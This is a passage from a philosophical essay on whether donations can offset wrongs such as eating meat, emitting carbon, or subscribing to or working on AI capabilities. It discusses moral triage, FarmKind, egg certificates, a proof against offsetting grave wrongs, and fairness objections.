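*Satisficing* consequentialism requires only that people do enough good, rather than the most good. John and colleagues argue that if "enough" means a fixed level of value in the world, then in a very good world people could do appalling things without bringing it below that level. If "enough" means coming close enough to the best available option, the donation does not help justify buying the steak. Suppose an act may fall short of the best option by no more than 5 units. Buying the steak falls short by 10 whether or not the customer is going to give the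 $50, so it is wrong either way.

Foerster describes a version that does permit some offsets, because it asks whether a person does enough good over a whole lifetime. Jeff's donations could bring him up to the required level, but so could any other good he had done. A surgeon who had saved hundreds of lives might not need to donate anything to make up for the steaks she eats.

A theory that judges rules instead of single acts could either allow or forbid meat offsets. If everyone obeyed, a rule to give money and also avoid meat would do more good than a rule that allowed people to eat meat and pay. But people might be more willing to follow the easier rule, in which case teaching it could do more good. Foerster thinks this is possible but unproven, since ordinary morality is also fairly easy to follow and doesn't seem to allow offsetting.

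### Moral triage

Foerster proposes an alternative that does not depend on any of these theories. He imagines waking up to find that he is failing to meet seventeen moral requirements. He knows he will not meet them all, because he is willing to give up only so much effort or well-being, so he has to decide which to tackle first.

Foerster thinks it is better to start with the duties that do the most good for the effort they take than with the most important ones. Foerster calls this *moral triaging*, after the way doctors decide whom to treat first when there are too many casualties. Suppose a person will put in 10 units of effort. One duty has an importance of 10 and takes all 10 units, while two others have an importance of eight each and take five units each. She achieves 16 if she starts with the most efficient duties, compared with 10 if she starts with the most important.

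If Jeff finds it easier to give $200 than to avoid meat, and the two are equally important, he should give the money first, because he may run out of willpower before he gets to his diet. Foerster rejects the objection that this amounts to planning to do wrong. He says Jeff is arranging his duties so that less harm results if he fails, and that Jeff should move on to the next duty if he has more willpower than he expected.

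Unlike an offset, triage does not make eating meat permissible. It also gives Jeff no reason to stop at $200, because if giving another $200 is still the easiest way for him to do good, he should do that before he turns to something harder. Triage therefore describes what Jeff has achieved more accurately than offsetting does, but it may cost him more.

### FarmKind's price for a diet

FarmKind sells the idea to people much like Jeff. Its calculator shows users how many animals their chosen diet affects and what an offset would cost. The figures draw on sources such as Our World in Data, and FarmKind says they include animals that die while being raised. By early 2026, offsetting a typical diet cost about $276 a year, not far from Jeff's $200.

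The calculator treats each species separately, so a user cannot offset harm to chickens by helping shrimp. This restriction seems unnecessary under Askell's argument, and it raises the price. One reader guessed that the price might fall to about $10 a year without it, and another, using different assumptions, calculated about two cents. These estimates differ so much that a donor who pays $276 can hardly be sure of having matched the harm, although FarmKind tries to err on the side of asking for too much.

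FarmKind's appeal reached a large audience in 2025 through Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel promised to give $250,000 if his listeners gave the same amount, and they gave more, according to Vox's *You feel guilty about eating meat. Can a donation fix your dilemma?* (2025), which describes both promise and perils in the approach. FarmKind says the appearance raised over $2.5 million.

In January 2026, FarmKind launched a more provocative campaign called "Forget Veganuary", a rival to Veganuary, which asks people to eat a vegan diet for the month. In FarmKind's campaign, three competitive eaters talked about offsetting their enormous meals. Salzani (2025), in *Forget Veganuary, Buy an Indulgence*, mocked the idea that people could keep eating as before, send some money and consider the matter settled.

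FarmKind's founders, who are both vegan, defended the campaign in *Reflections on FarmKind's January media campaign* but apologised for how they ran it. They estimated that it raised between $16,692 and $59,262. The lower figure is less than the campaign cost, and one commenter pointed out that some of the new donors would probably have donated anyway.

It isn't clear that people need to hear about offsets to donate. *Should animal advocates treat veganism as a supererogatory* reports a survey by the research group Rethink Priorities for FarmKind. People found donating much easier than changing their diet, but a message that presented donating as the easier alternative worked no better than a plain request for money. Neither message made people think worse of changing their diet.

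For some donors, though, the offset seems to be the reason for giving. A commenter on the *Reflections* expects to spend about $54,000 on offsets over a lifetime and puts the chance of becoming a lifelong vegan at under 5 per cent. This example supports FarmKind's modest claim that donating is better than not donating, but not the claim that the donor's meals are permissible. FarmKind also invites people to sponsor a stranger's diet, so even someone who eats no meat can pay for an offset.

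FarmKind also describes donating as a form of reparations for the animals a person has already eaten, though it concedes that the money cannot help those animals. Reparations normally go to the victims or their heirs, so calling the donation reparations overstates what it does. The idea still has some merit, because giving up meat doesn't help those animals either, and a donation at least does some good on a scale comparable to the harm.

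### An egg for an egg

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to offset eggs without leaving a hen worse off. Under this proposal, which he later called *Demand offsetting*, a farm raises hens to a high standard but sells their eggs on the wholesale market as ordinary eggs. It recovers the extra cost by selling a separate certificate for each egg.

Suppose someone eats a croissant made with a factory-farmed egg and buys a certificate. The croissant adds one egg to demand and the certificate adds one to supply. The price of eggs stays the same, so factory farms have no reason to produce more. Christiano thinks this should satisfy almost anyone who is comfortable eating humane eggs.

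For the offset to work, the farm has to sell its eggs without the humane label. If it sold them as humane, the buyer would probably be someone who wanted humane eggs anyway, and factory farms would sell as many eggs as before. Manifold Markets' *Egg offsets*, a plan for putting the proposal into practice, requires a producer of good eggs and a buyer willing to use them in place of regular ones without taking the credit.

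If the market responds as Christiano describes, no hen is caged because of the croissant. The purchase and the certificate also affect the same quantity, the number of eggs factory farms can sell, as Deigan's rule requires. The customer does not have to work out how many fish are worth a chicken or how likely a campaign is to succeed. She could still buy the certificate and skip the croissant, but anyone who eats a humane egg could likewise buy a certificate and skip the egg.

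The match is less exact if the two eggs enter different markets. A croissant in Ohio might lead one farm to add a hen while a certificate in California leads another to remove one. The number of caged hens would stay the same, but the hen in Ohio would be no better off than the victims of Nikita's storms.

Christiano gives another reason to prefer certificates. Most animal charities work by persuading other people to make a sacrifice, such as eating less meat or paying for better conditions. He finds this ethically questionable as an offset compared with making the sacrifice oneself. Jeff, for example, keeps eating bacon and pays a charity to persuade other people to give it up.

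The closer match is expensive. Christiano estimates that it costs about $0.50 an egg, or $130 a year for someone who eats five a week. Holly Morgan roughly compares campaigns against cages with buying cage-free eggs. A hen lays about 300 eggs a year, and each cage-free egg costs 11 cents more, so a shopper pays an extra $33 to keep one hen out of a cage for a year. An earlier estimate, with an updated success rate, implies that campaigns achieve 75 such years per dollar. If that is right, they do about 2,500 times as much per dollar.

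Christiano's certificates would pay for better conditions than a cage-free barn, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is very large. Broome faced the same kind of choice, between offsetting carbon and curing tuberculosis. A person who wants to help hens should give to the campaign, but someone trying to avoid harming any should buy the certificate or stop eating eggs.

### Giving without the subscription or the job

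The ChatGPT subscriber who gave $480 to match two years of fees could have cancelled and given $960 at no extra cost. Like Jeff, the subscriber can do the good without the harm. Triage would be a better defence than offsetting if giving money is much easier than managing without the service. But the subscriber would then still have reason to cancel later, and the size of the fee would be no reason to stop giving at $480.

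An engineer who says her salary pays for her donations may have a better answer. Suppose she earns $300,000 at an AI company, could earn $200,000 elsewhere, and needs $150,000 for taxes and living costs in either job. She could donate up to $150,000 a year if she works on AI and up to $50,000 if she doesn't. If she donates $40,000, she could have done so from either job, and her position is the same as Jeff's. If she donates $150,000, $100,000 of it is available only because she works on AI.

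By Foerster's definition, that $100,000 is not an offset, because she cannot give it without doing the harm. John and colleagues mention a similar exception for someone whose business trip earns the money that pays for its carbon. They doubt that this is offsetting and suggest that it is choosing the lesser evil. A consequentialist would say the engineer should compare the harm of her job with the good that $100,000 does, leaving out the $50,000 she could have given anyway. She can also count any matching donations from her employer if the company would not have given that money away without her.

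A benefit does not always justify the harm it depends on. The rescuer who steps on a bystander's foot acts rightly, but the surgeon who kills one person to save five does not. Using the earlier invented figure, an engineer who adds two in a billion to everyone's risk of death causes 16 expected deaths among eight billion people. At the malaria charity's prices, donating $100,000 would save 20 to 33 lives. If she took the job, she would be risking some people's lives to save others, which is closer to what the surgeon does, although the net saving of lives and the tiny risk to each person make her look like the rescuer.

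### Victims whom safety work does not help

If an AI catastrophe would threaten everyone, a safety donation protects the same people a subscriber endangers, so they are not in the position of Jeff's animals. But some other victims of AI are in that position, like the animals in meals that FarmKind's donors have already eaten. For example, a pensioner who has already lost her savings to a caller with a cloned voice gains nothing from later research on detecting such calls, although the research may protect other pensioners.

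Safety research can also do little for people who lose out because AI works as intended. An illustrator whose clients switch to AI pictures is not helped by a more reliable image generator, which might lead her remaining clients to switch too. She benefits slightly from a lower risk of catastrophe, but that does not replace her lost income.

Christiano's method suggests an offset that more closely matches the harm to an illustrator who loses work to AI. A customer who makes pictures with AI could spend what she saves on commissioning illustrators, and so restore the demand she removed. The money might go to a different illustrator, but it would reach the same market. Spending it this way would also use up the saving that made AI attractive.

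Acceleration is harder to match in this way. Eggs are interchangeable, so an extra humane egg can replace a factory egg, but a subscription speeds up AI by helping to pay for the next model. To cancel that effect within the market, a subscriber would have to divert as much revenue from the leading companies, perhaps by paying for other people to use an older model instead. A campaign for regulation might achieve much more per dollar, but it would mean slower progress for other customers while she kept her subscription. Christiano had the same concern about paying others to give up meat.

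## Whether some wrongs are too grave to offset

Many people who would offset a flight would be appalled by an offer to offset a murder. In a case John and colleagues call Arsonist's Indulgence, Marvin, who enjoys arson, burns down a house with a family of six inside. He knows that this is wrong, so he gives a large sum to an organisation that improves the fire safety of new buildings in low-income countries. His gift prevents at least as many similar deaths as he caused. John and colleagues think Marvin clearly acts wrongly whether or not he makes the gift.

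The gift is non-compensatory and on-target, because it saves people from fires but does nothing for the family. John and colleagues put Nikita's trees in the same category, because they protect different people from those her flight harms. Anyone who excuses Nikita and condemns Marvin must explain the difference. Their wrongs differ in gravity, since Marvin kills six people and Nikita's flight causes about 0.0014 expected deaths, but John and colleagues argue, with a short proof, that a difference of degree cannot justify treating the two cases differently.

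### Five conditions that conflict

The proof uses five conditions, each of which seems true:

1. *Minimal Offsetting*: at least one act that would otherwise be wrong becomes permissible if the person follows it with a non-compensatory, on-target offset.
2. *No Extreme Offsets*: at least one act is so wrong that no possible offset could make it permissible.
3. *Non-Arbitrariness*: if some offset can make an act permissible, then some offset, perhaps a larger one, can do the same for any act that is only negligibly worse.
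4. *Transitivity*: if A is no less serious a wrong than B, and B is no less serious than C, then A is no less serious than C.
5. *Deontic Density*: if one act is more than negligibly worse than another, there is a possible act that falls between them.

Suppose it is wrong to snap a colleague's pencil, but giving pencils to a school would make it permissible. Imagine a row of acts that starts with the pencil and ends with Marvin's fire, each slightly worse than the one before. Deontic Density guarantees that there are acts to fill the row, and Transitivity guarantees that each act is worse than all the earlier ones. If an offset can excuse the first act, then by Non-Arbitrariness some offset can excuse the second, and so on until some offset excuses the fire. The same argument works for a row ending in any act, however terrible, which contradicts No Extreme Offsets. The five conditions therefore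 cannot all be true.

A simple way to build such a row is to vary the risk. John and colleagues suggest starting with an act that causes a paper cut and ending with a murder. Each act in between may turn out to be harmless, but has a slightly higher chance of being murder than the one before. With 1,000 steps, each would raise that chance by only a tenth of a percentage point.

This row of gradually rising risks also repairs a small flaw in the proof, which is that Deontic Density as worded allows gaps in seriousness. Suppose acts could score anything below 1 or above 3 for seriousness, but nothing from 1 to 3. Any two scores would still have another between them (0.95 lies between 0.9 and 3.1, for example), so Deontic Density would hold, but no series of small steps would cross the gap. The row has no such gap, provided that an act becomes gradually more wrong as it becomes more likely to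 kill.

### Rejecting every such offset

John and colleagues give up Minimal Offsetting and so hold that no non-compensatory offset ever makes a wrong act permissible. They point out that people already think this way about most small wrongs. Someone who punches a colleague can't make the punch permissible by giving a large sum to an anti-bullying charity. They suspect that people are more lenient about carbon emissions because many of the victims are anonymous and poor, or not yet born.

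They also explain why carbon offsets might seem to work when they don't. Once Nikita has flown, she may have a duty to pay for the trees. People then confuse the judgement that she ought to pay with the judgement that she has done nothing wrong if she pays.

They admit that this conclusion implies that everyone who relies on an ordinary carbon offset acts wrongly. Elson, who argues that shifting climate harm from some people to others need not be unjust, would have to reject one of the other four conditions instead.

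An example from a talk by Askell gives some reason to doubt the blanket rejection of offsetting. Someone gives their sister a paper cut and makes up for it by devoting the rest of their life to helping others, saving thousands of people. The blogger Scott Alexander, who recalls the example, says that nearly everyone finds this acceptable. He is less comfortable with a person who only prevents one paper cut elsewhere. But the sister still has a complaint about being cut, so the example may show only that the person has ended up far from blameworthy, which is a weaker claim than that the cut was permissible.

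### Accepting offsets for everything

Someone could instead give up No Extreme Offsets and say that a large enough gift would excuse even Marvin. John and colleagues consider this absurd, since it would also excuse genocide. Askell had already worried in *Can we offset immorality?* that her defence of paying to offset a steak would extend to theft and torture if the payment were high enough.

In practice, she thought, people may offset trivial wrongs at most. She gave three reasons. The worse an act is, the less likely it is that doing and offsetting it is the best option a person would actually take. A society where people did serious wrongs and offset them would be a terrible place to live, so anyone who weakens the norm against this does a lot of harm. And a person who gets into the habit of offsetting will probably do much less good over a lifetime than one who tries to be as moral as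 possible.

All three reasons depend on circumstances, and Askell thought this should trouble anyone who judges acts only by harm and benefit. Suppose Marvin will die tomorrow, nobody will ever learn who started the fire, and he will make the gift only if he can burn the house first. His example can't weaken any norm, and he has no time to form bad habits. If his gift would save seven people, the fire seems justified under a theory that counts only harms and benefits. Askell's reasons explain why grave offsets usually turn out badly, but they don't account for the family's own complaint.

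### Sharp, vague and gradual limits

An intermediate view is that people can offset some wrongs but not the gravest. Its defenders have to deny Non-Arbitrariness. In John and colleagues' example, a gift of $10,000 to a workplace safety organisation might excuse breaking a colleague's arm, but even millions of dollars could not excuse breaking it in some slightly more egregious way. They doubt that anyone could find a principled reason for such a limit, because the two acts differ by an arbitrarily small amount.

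A natural reply is that the limit is vague. A few grains of sand are not a heap and a million can be, yet adding one grain never seems to turn something into a heap. Most people still think heaps exist and conclude only that the word has no exact boundary that anyone could point to. A defender of offsets could say the same about the series of acts from the pencil to the fire.

John and colleagues do not discuss vagueness by name. Their demand for a principled reason works well against someone who names a precise limit, but less well against someone who says the limit is vague. Still, vagueness is not a complete answer. Something that is barely a heap hardly differs from something that just falls short of being one, whereas the limit on offsetting is supposed to separate acts that a donation makes entirely innocent from acts that stay seriously wrong. Calling that limit vague does not explain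 why a donation would achieve so much less for a slightly graver wrong.

A gradual limit avoids this problem. Suppose each wrong has a score for seriousness, and no donation can remove more than 10 points. A large enough donation then makes an act that scores 9 permissible, but it leaves an act that scores 11 with 1 point and Marvin's fire, which scores 1,000, with 990. The limit at 10 is still exact, but an act just above it is only barely wrong after such a donation.

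John and colleagues accept a limit like this themselves. They think killing someone can be permissible if it is necessary to save a certain number of people, but slightly wrong if it would save one fewer. If that limit is tolerable, one can accept their proof without giving up offsets altogether. But although the gradual limit makes offsetting possible, it gives no reason to believe in it, because it does not explain why helping strangers should remove even 10 points.

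They consider two other ways to avoid the conclusion. Denying Transitivity is unpromising because the seriousness of a wrong seems to be a simple quantity, like weight. Denying Deontic Density means sorting wrongs into classes, so that everything in the worst class is much worse than anything outside it. Murder could then be too grave to offset because it belongs to a class of its own.

However, the classes tend to overlap. Manslaughter with a weak intention to injure someone may be no worse than manslaughter through extreme and vicious recklessness, even if the law treats the first as a higher degree of the crime. The series of gradually increasing risks also undermines the classes, since it runs smoothly from a harmless act to a murder. Keeping the classes apart would require a point at which a tiny increase in the chance of killing makes an act far worse.

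### Why carbon and not cities

Scott Alexander agrees with Askell that people can offset carbon but not the destruction of a city. He attributes the difference to the kind of wrong rather than its size, and he distinguishes axiology, morality and law.

*Axiology* is the study of which states of the world are better or worse. By that measure, murdering a neighbour and failing to pay for a child's treatment for parasitic worms are alike in that each leaves one more person dead. *Morality*, as Alexander uses the word, is a set of rules that people with limited knowledge and willpower can follow and expect one another to follow. These rules forbid murder but do not require the donation. *Law* puts some of these rules into a form that police and courts can apply. For example, a world without alcohol might be better than this one, but morality requires only that people drink responsibly, and the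 law bans only drink-driving.

Alexander argues that people can offset violations of axiology but not of morality. Emissions make the world worse without breaking any rule that people rely on each other to keep, so it is fine to make up for them by improving the world. Murder breaks such a rule and weakens the trust that communities depend on. Alexander thinks nobody really knows how much good would make up for that damage, although he would accept a murder that cured all cancer forever.

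On this account, a huge harm can be easier to offset than a tiny one. Alexander says nobody should object to a power plant that emits a million tonnes of carbon a year if its builder prevents 1.1 million tonnes elsewhere. But he would be uncomfortable with someone who spat in a stranger's face and gave to a fund that prevents spitting. At John and colleagues' rate of deaths per tonne, the power plant causes about 226 expected deaths a year. If they are right that preventing emissions elsewhere saves different people, the plant is much harder to justify than Alexander suggests.

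His distinction gives a principled reason to reject Non-Arbitrariness, because two acts can be about equally serious even though only one breaks a rule. The series of risks is harder for him to handle. Driving to work carries a small chance of killing someone and breaks no rule, firing into a crowd breaks an important one, and countless acts fall between them. He could answer that people need clear rules and have to draw the line somewhere, as the law does when it sets an age of consent. Such a convention can be useful even if the acts on either side of the line hardly differ.

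Conventions can also be unjust. Alexander thinks eating meat breaks no moral rule, partly because nobody expects people to abstain. In a society that accepted slavery, a slaveholder could have defended owning slaves the same way and offered to pay for someone else's freedom as an offset. Alexander calls his account hand-wavy, and it explains which offsets a community can tolerate better than it explains what the victims are owed.

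### From a $20 subscription to leading research

Contributions to AI acceleration could fall almost anywhere on the scale from the pencil to the fire. The table uses the earlier invented figures for a subscriber and an engineer, and adds another invented figure for the leader of a major programme of capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. It assumes that a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, who would each lose forty years of life.

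| | Added chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Expected loss of life per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber at $20 a month | 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | about a thousandth of a second |
| Engineer | 2 in a billion | 16 | 2.5 seconds |
| Leader of a research programme | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 21 minutes |

The engineer's work is worse than Marvin's fire in expected deaths but far less serious in what each person loses, because Marvin takes decades from each of his victims and she takes 2.5 seconds from each person affected. She also doesn't intend to kill anyone. John and colleagues say that risking killing someone is less wrong than killing them under any plausible non-consequentialist theory. These differences don't make 16 expected deaths trivial, but they do make adding up expected deaths a poor way to compare her with a murderer.

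Many people fall between the rows of the table, such as sales staff, junior engineers and senior researchers. If a donation excuses the subscriber, then either some donation also excuses the programme's leader or there is a limit somewhere between them. If the limit is gradual, a donation might remove all the wrong in subscribing but hardly any of the wrong in running the programme.

The engineer cannot get under the limit by offsetting one day at a time. If her work causes 16 expected deaths over ten years of 220 working days each, a single day causes about 0.007 expected deaths, slightly fewer than the subscription. But John and colleagues apply their conditions to sets of actions as well as single actions, so her ten years of work count together.

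People who follow AI closely disagree about how grave it is to work on AI capabilities. On the forum LessWrong, a researcher at OpenAI proposed a pledge in which safety staff at AI companies would promise not to work on capabilities. Someone else suggested that employees could instead pledge to offset some of the harm from their capabilities work by donating to safety causes. Another participant compared this to a legal system that let people offset murder. The person who had suggested offsets agreed that murder would be a strange thing to offset, but said it wasn't clear that capabilities work is as grave as murder, except to a select few, and compared it to carbon, meat and paying for a licence to pollute.

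Another commenter answered that nobody can offset creating a "world ender". The two claims are compatible, because one engineer among thousands does not create such a system alone, and nobody knows whether the companies will build one. The commenter added that some things have no practical offset because it would cost far more than people who offset are used to paying. That objection applies to cheap offsets and leaves open whether a very expensive one could work.

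Much of the disagreement is about the facts. One participant in a related discussion takes the risk of extinction seriously but thinks it is tiny over the next few decades, and feels good about accelerating capabilities at OpenAI. A reader replying to *Safety researchers should take public stance* declines to take the steps it recommends to employees of AI companies. The reader doubts that a ban on superintelligence is politically feasible and does not think AI safety is so hard that every current plan is doomed.

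If the danger is tiny, each employee's share of it is tiny too. An employee with good evidence that the danger is tiny is very unlike Marvin, who knows what his fire will do. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely and speeds up AI for the salary is much closer to him. People who want to offset their work also tend to be closer to Marvin, since they already believe that their work does harm.

Popular opinion does not settle how grave the work is. A commenter on *The case for offsetting meat consumption* observes that people reject murder offsets because murder feels deeply immoral, while eating meat does not because most people do it every day. Working for a technology company feels at least as normal. That explains why an AI offset sounds less shocking than Marvin's, but people have felt comfortable with practices that were very wrong.

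In Alexander's account, however, whether a wrong can be offset depends partly on what people condemn. Buying a subscription breaks no widely shared rule today, so a subscriber could offset it as she would a flight. One participant in the discussion of the pledge wants building AI to be widely seen as bad, so that talented people feel dirty for joining in. If that norm took hold, a donation that offset an engineer's work one year might not offset it the next, even if the work and its dangers stayed the same. That is a strange result for anyone who thinks the work is wrong because it endangers people.

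### When everyone shares the risk

The proof is about offsets that benefit people other than those harmed. Marvin lets one family die and saves others, but a catastrophe that would kill everyone leaves no second group for a safety donation to save. The subscriber's defenders therefore don't have to accept Minimal Offsetting, and the proof as it stands does not apply to her.

John and colleagues could still use the case of Carolina, the mercenary with the vest, to object to an offset that leaves nobody's prospects worse. But in Carolina's case, one civilian in the crowd may die while the vest saves another. That cannot happen if a catastrophe kills everyone or no one.

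A critic could adapt the proof to offsets of this kind. The series of cases would start with a subscriber who adds a one-in-a-trillion risk of death and then removes it. It would end with a developer who raises everyone's risk of death by ten percentage points and pays for research that lowers it by the same amount. If the subscriber's conduct is permissible, Non-Arbitrariness implies that the developer's is too.

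This is less absurd than excusing Marvin. When an offset prevents harm, it can excuse a grave act as easily as a minor one. If Hiroki had dropped a boulder towards a crowd and been certain to catch it, he would have harmed nobody. The developer is alarming because she cannot be certain that her offset will work. Suppose she and the subscriber both overestimate what their donations achieve, so that a tenth of the risk each added remains. The subscriber's mistake results in 0.0008 expected deaths, and the developer's in 80 million. So even if no wrong is too grave to offset in principle, the gravity of a wrong is a reason to demand much better evidence before anyone relies on an offset.

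Some people would still say that nobody may risk everyone's life for her own benefit, however reliably she removes an equal danger. They can't object that the developer makes anyone's prospects worse, but they could say that if her system killed everyone, she would have killed them, whereas otherwise somebody else would have. Byrne's distinction between killing and increasing a risk supports this objection, which applies more clearly to the developer than to a subscriber who only helps pay for the system.

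The original proof does apply to harms that fall on some people and not others. If an engineer's work helps criminals attack one hospital and she pays to protect the computers at another, she benefits different patients from those she endangered. To claim that the payment makes her work permissible, she has to accept Minimal Offsetting and therefore reject one of the other four conditions.

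## Buying one's way out: objections from fairness and attitude

Even if an AI subscriber's donation removed exactly as much danger as her fees add, for the same people and in time, some critics would say that she had bought her way out of something she ought to have done herself. Hyams and Fawcett (2013), in *The ethics of carbon offsetting*, trace the disputes over carbon offsets to disagreement about how much good offsets do and, more fundamentally, about the right way to fulfil a duty to cut emissions. Better measurement could settle only the first disagreement.

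Many objections to offsets were first made against emissions trading, in which governments limit pollution and let companies or countries buy and sell permits to pollute. Spiekermann (2014), in *Buying Low, Flying High*, takes five of them from Caney and Hepburn's *Carbon Trading* (2011): that nobody may own a permit to pollute, that each polluter must make its own cuts, that trading harms vulnerable people, that it is wrong to put a price on the environment, and that trading turns a fine into a fee. Caney and Hepburn accept only objections about how trading distributes benefits and burdens, and conclude that governments should reform carbon markets rather than abolish them.

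### What permits share with indulgences

The medieval Church sold indulgences, which were supposed to shorten sinners' punishment after death. Goodin (1994), in *Selling Environmental Indulgences*, compares them with charges and permits for pollution. He begins with the economists' argument that people damage the environment because they don't pay the full cost of what they do, and so should be charged for it. According to *Market Based Solutions*, which summarises a 1992 version of the argument, Goodin thinks such charges amount to selling rights to destroy nature and are open to much the same objections as indulgences were.

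Three features of indulgences carry over. First, the seller does not own what it sells. Forgiveness was God's to grant, and a government looks after nature for later generations without owning it. Second, the sale turns a fine, which expresses disapproval of what someone did, into a fee, which is only the cost of doing it. Third, it excuses some people from a rule that still binds everyone else.

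Caney and Hepburn point out that the complaint about ownership would apply equally to a government that gave permits away and banned their resale, so it is not specific to trading. It applies to AI offsets only if the donor treats her receipt as permission. A safety organisation has no authority to waive the claims of the people she endangers, but if her donation leaves them in no more danger than before, they have no such claims.

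The complaint about exemptions is harder to dismiss. Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek, in *The Morality of Market Mechanisms to Control Pollution*, reject the charge that selling environmental indulgences unfairly favours the rich. Caney and Hepburn, more cautiously, say that how objectionable an exemption is depends heavily on whether the scheme allocates it fairly.

If offsetting a year's AI subscription cost $240, a consultant would hardly notice the expense, but a student might have to cancel the subscription and then compete for jobs against people who could afford to keep theirs. Much of this unfairness comes from unequal wealth, which also affects who can afford the subscription itself. Charging richer customers more would equalise the sacrifice, but the payments would no longer match the danger each customer adds.

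The exemption could matter more between companies. If developers could keep building more powerful models as long as they paid for enough safety research, the richest would continue and the others would have to stop. Even if the research cancelled the added danger, the richest companies would end up with more control over a powerful technology, and the donation would not address objections to that.

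### Paying instead of sharing the sacrifice

The philosopher Michael Sandel attacked emissions trading in a 1997 newspaper article, when the United States wanted a climate treaty to let countries pay for cuts elsewhere instead of making their own. He argued that paying removes the stigma that pollution should carry, and that rich countries that buy their way out of cuts undermine the shared sacrifice on which future cooperation depends. In one of his examples, a wealthy hiker throws a beer can into the Grand Canyon and hires someone to pick up litter in the Himalayas. Sandel concedes that, unlike litter in a landscape, carbon has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, but he still thinks the payment encourages rich people to treat nature as a dumping ground.

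Sandel later softened his view. He allowed that emitting carbon dioxide isn't wrong in itself, since everyone does it by breathing out, and said the proper target of disapproval is a wasteful way of life. He thinks the projects that offsets fund are worthwhile, but he worries that the owner of a huge, fuel-hungry car will feel absolved and put off replacing it, and that pressure for collective action will fade. He admits that this worry is speculative.

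Caney and Hepburn reply that anyone who insists on personal emissions cuts needs to explain why people can't meet an environmental duty in other ways. Most people contribute to schools and roads by paying taxes, and nobody accuses them of evading a duty to build the roads themselves. Sandel's defenders sometimes answer with the example of military service, where paying a substitute seems wrong. Spiekermann doubts the comparison, because the substitute soldier takes a serious risk of injury or death, whereas people who cut emissions for a fee usually run no particular risk and often benefit. The same is true of safety researchers, most of whom are glad to have the work.

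There is some evidence for the prediction that payment weakens restraint. Caney and Hepburn cite *A Fine is a Price*, a study by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini on how people come to treat fines as fees. When day-care centres began to charge parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. The charge seems to have relieved parents of the guilt they had felt about keeping the staff waiting.

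Most people who pay for AI feel no guilt about it, so an offset has little guilt to relieve. Capabilities work is different because some people are trying to create a norm against it, which offsets could weaken. A company could advertise "safety-neutral" subscriptions, much as Land Rover sold new cars with offsets for the first 45,000 miles, and its engineers could tell critics that they had already paid to offset their work. On the other hand, an engineer who offsets her work publicly admits that it does harm, which may help the norm's supporters. The appeals in FarmKind's survey did not make people think worse of changing their diet, which is mildly reassuring, but the effect of a single message is a poor guide to the effect of years of advertising.

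In a LessWrong discussion of a pledge not to work on capabilities, one participant listed three things such a pledge might do: stop employees from gradually getting used to risky conduct, show outsiders that they can trust the people who sign, and make pressure from inside the company easier to resist. The participant did not think an offset would do any of these. Outsiders can often tell whether an engineer has moved to a capabilities team, but would find it much harder to judge whether her donations had balanced her work. An offset could therefore cancel her share of the danger and still be a bad substitute for the pledge.

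### Cheap because others don't pay

When Spiekermann flew from London to Hamburg, the airline offered to offset his 175 kilograms of carbon dioxide for £2.31, or about £13 a tonne. Like Berkey, he thinks offsets are cheap because so few people buy them. In 2010, they covered about 131 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than half a per cent of the world's emissions.

Spiekermann asks whether a frequent flier who takes advantage of this has done enough. One principle, adapted from the philosopher Liam Murphy, would require him to sacrifice as much as he would have to if everyone complied. (Berkey reaches a similar conclusion about the price of carbon.) Spiekermann tests the principle on four people who live around a lake and catch too many fish. Each could make up for their own catch by paying for a breeding programme, which costs £100 a year if only one of them pays. If all four do, the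 supplier raises the price to £400 each.

Suppose only one of the neighbours pays. Her £100 replaces all the fish she takes, but under Murphy's principle she would have to spend £400, enough for two programmes at the supplier's price of £200 each. Spiekermann sees no reason to demand more of her just because her neighbours do not pay. He concludes that a flier who buys cheap offsets has met his obligation if the offsets are genuine.

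Spiekermann objects to the motive of people who offset only while it is cheap, because they would stop if others joined in and the price rose. He says many Kantians would think less of an act done from such a fickle motive, and some would call it impermissible, but he does not settle the question. Consequentialists would worry instead that a scheme built on such motives would collapse as it grew. In the meantime, it gives people the impression that a few pounds are enough and that they need not change how they live.

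Baras rejects the complaint about motive because he sees no close link between buying a cheap offset and not caring about the harm. Even where the link exists, it seems to count against the person more than the act. A diner who pays her bill has still paid, even if she would have sneaked out had it been three times as large. Her motive matters to a restaurant planning to raise its prices, and for the same reason Spiekermann's worry is a good one for anyone designing a large offset scheme.

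Spiekermann's defence of the lone fisher may not carry over to AI. It assumes that her neighbours can still reverse the damage later, and he contrasts the lake with emergencies, where someone has to act at once and the people responsible are not available. If AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe within a few years, customers who fail to pay now may never be able to make up for it. A donor might then have to do more than cancel her own share. Spiekermann would probably tell her first to support political efforts to make everybody comply, which he recommends when disaster is not imminent.

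### If every subscriber tried to offset

Safety organisations can use only a limited amount of extra money well, because they need trained researchers, who are scarce, and time to supervise them. Suppose 100 million subscribers each owed $50 a year to offset their fees, or $5 billion in total, but the organisations could use only another $1 billion well. Only a fifth of the subscribers could then offset their fees, and the remaining $4 billion would do little good.

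Spiekermann tests a person's rule of conduct by asking what would happen if more people complied with it. A rule of offsetting at any price fails because there may not be enough projects for everyone. He suspects that many people offset only while it is cheap, but this rule also fails, because they would stop once the price rose. A third rule, to offset if possible and otherwise emit no more than a permissible amount, passes. An AI customer who follows it may rely on a donation this year if she would cancel her subscription should the organisations run out of useful work to fund.

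The fact that not everyone could offset their AI use with a small donation does not by itself make it wrong for one person to do so. Spiekermann observes that it is acceptable to shop on Tuesday nights to avoid the crowds, even though this would fail if everyone did it. But a company that tells all its customers they can use AI as much as they like and cancel the danger with a small donation is making a promise that only a few of them could rely on.

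The person who suggested offsets on LessWrong guessed that companies spend about 1,000 times as much on capabilities as anyone spends on safety, and thought that if all employees gave 10 per cent of their pay to safety, the ratio would fall to about 10 to 1. That holds only if salaries make up all of the spending on capabilities, but much of it goes on chips and electricity. If salaries were a fifth of the total, the pledge would bring the ratio down only to about 50 to 1. Even that would be a twentyfold increase in safety spending, which the field probably could not absorb quickly.

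### Is offsetting as good as abstaining?

Baras makes the most systematic case that offsetting falls short. He attacks the view that emitting and offsetting is morally equivalent to not emitting, which he takes to depend on two premises:

1. Emitting and offsetting has the same net result as not emitting.
2. Other things being equal, the net result is all that matters morally about emissions.

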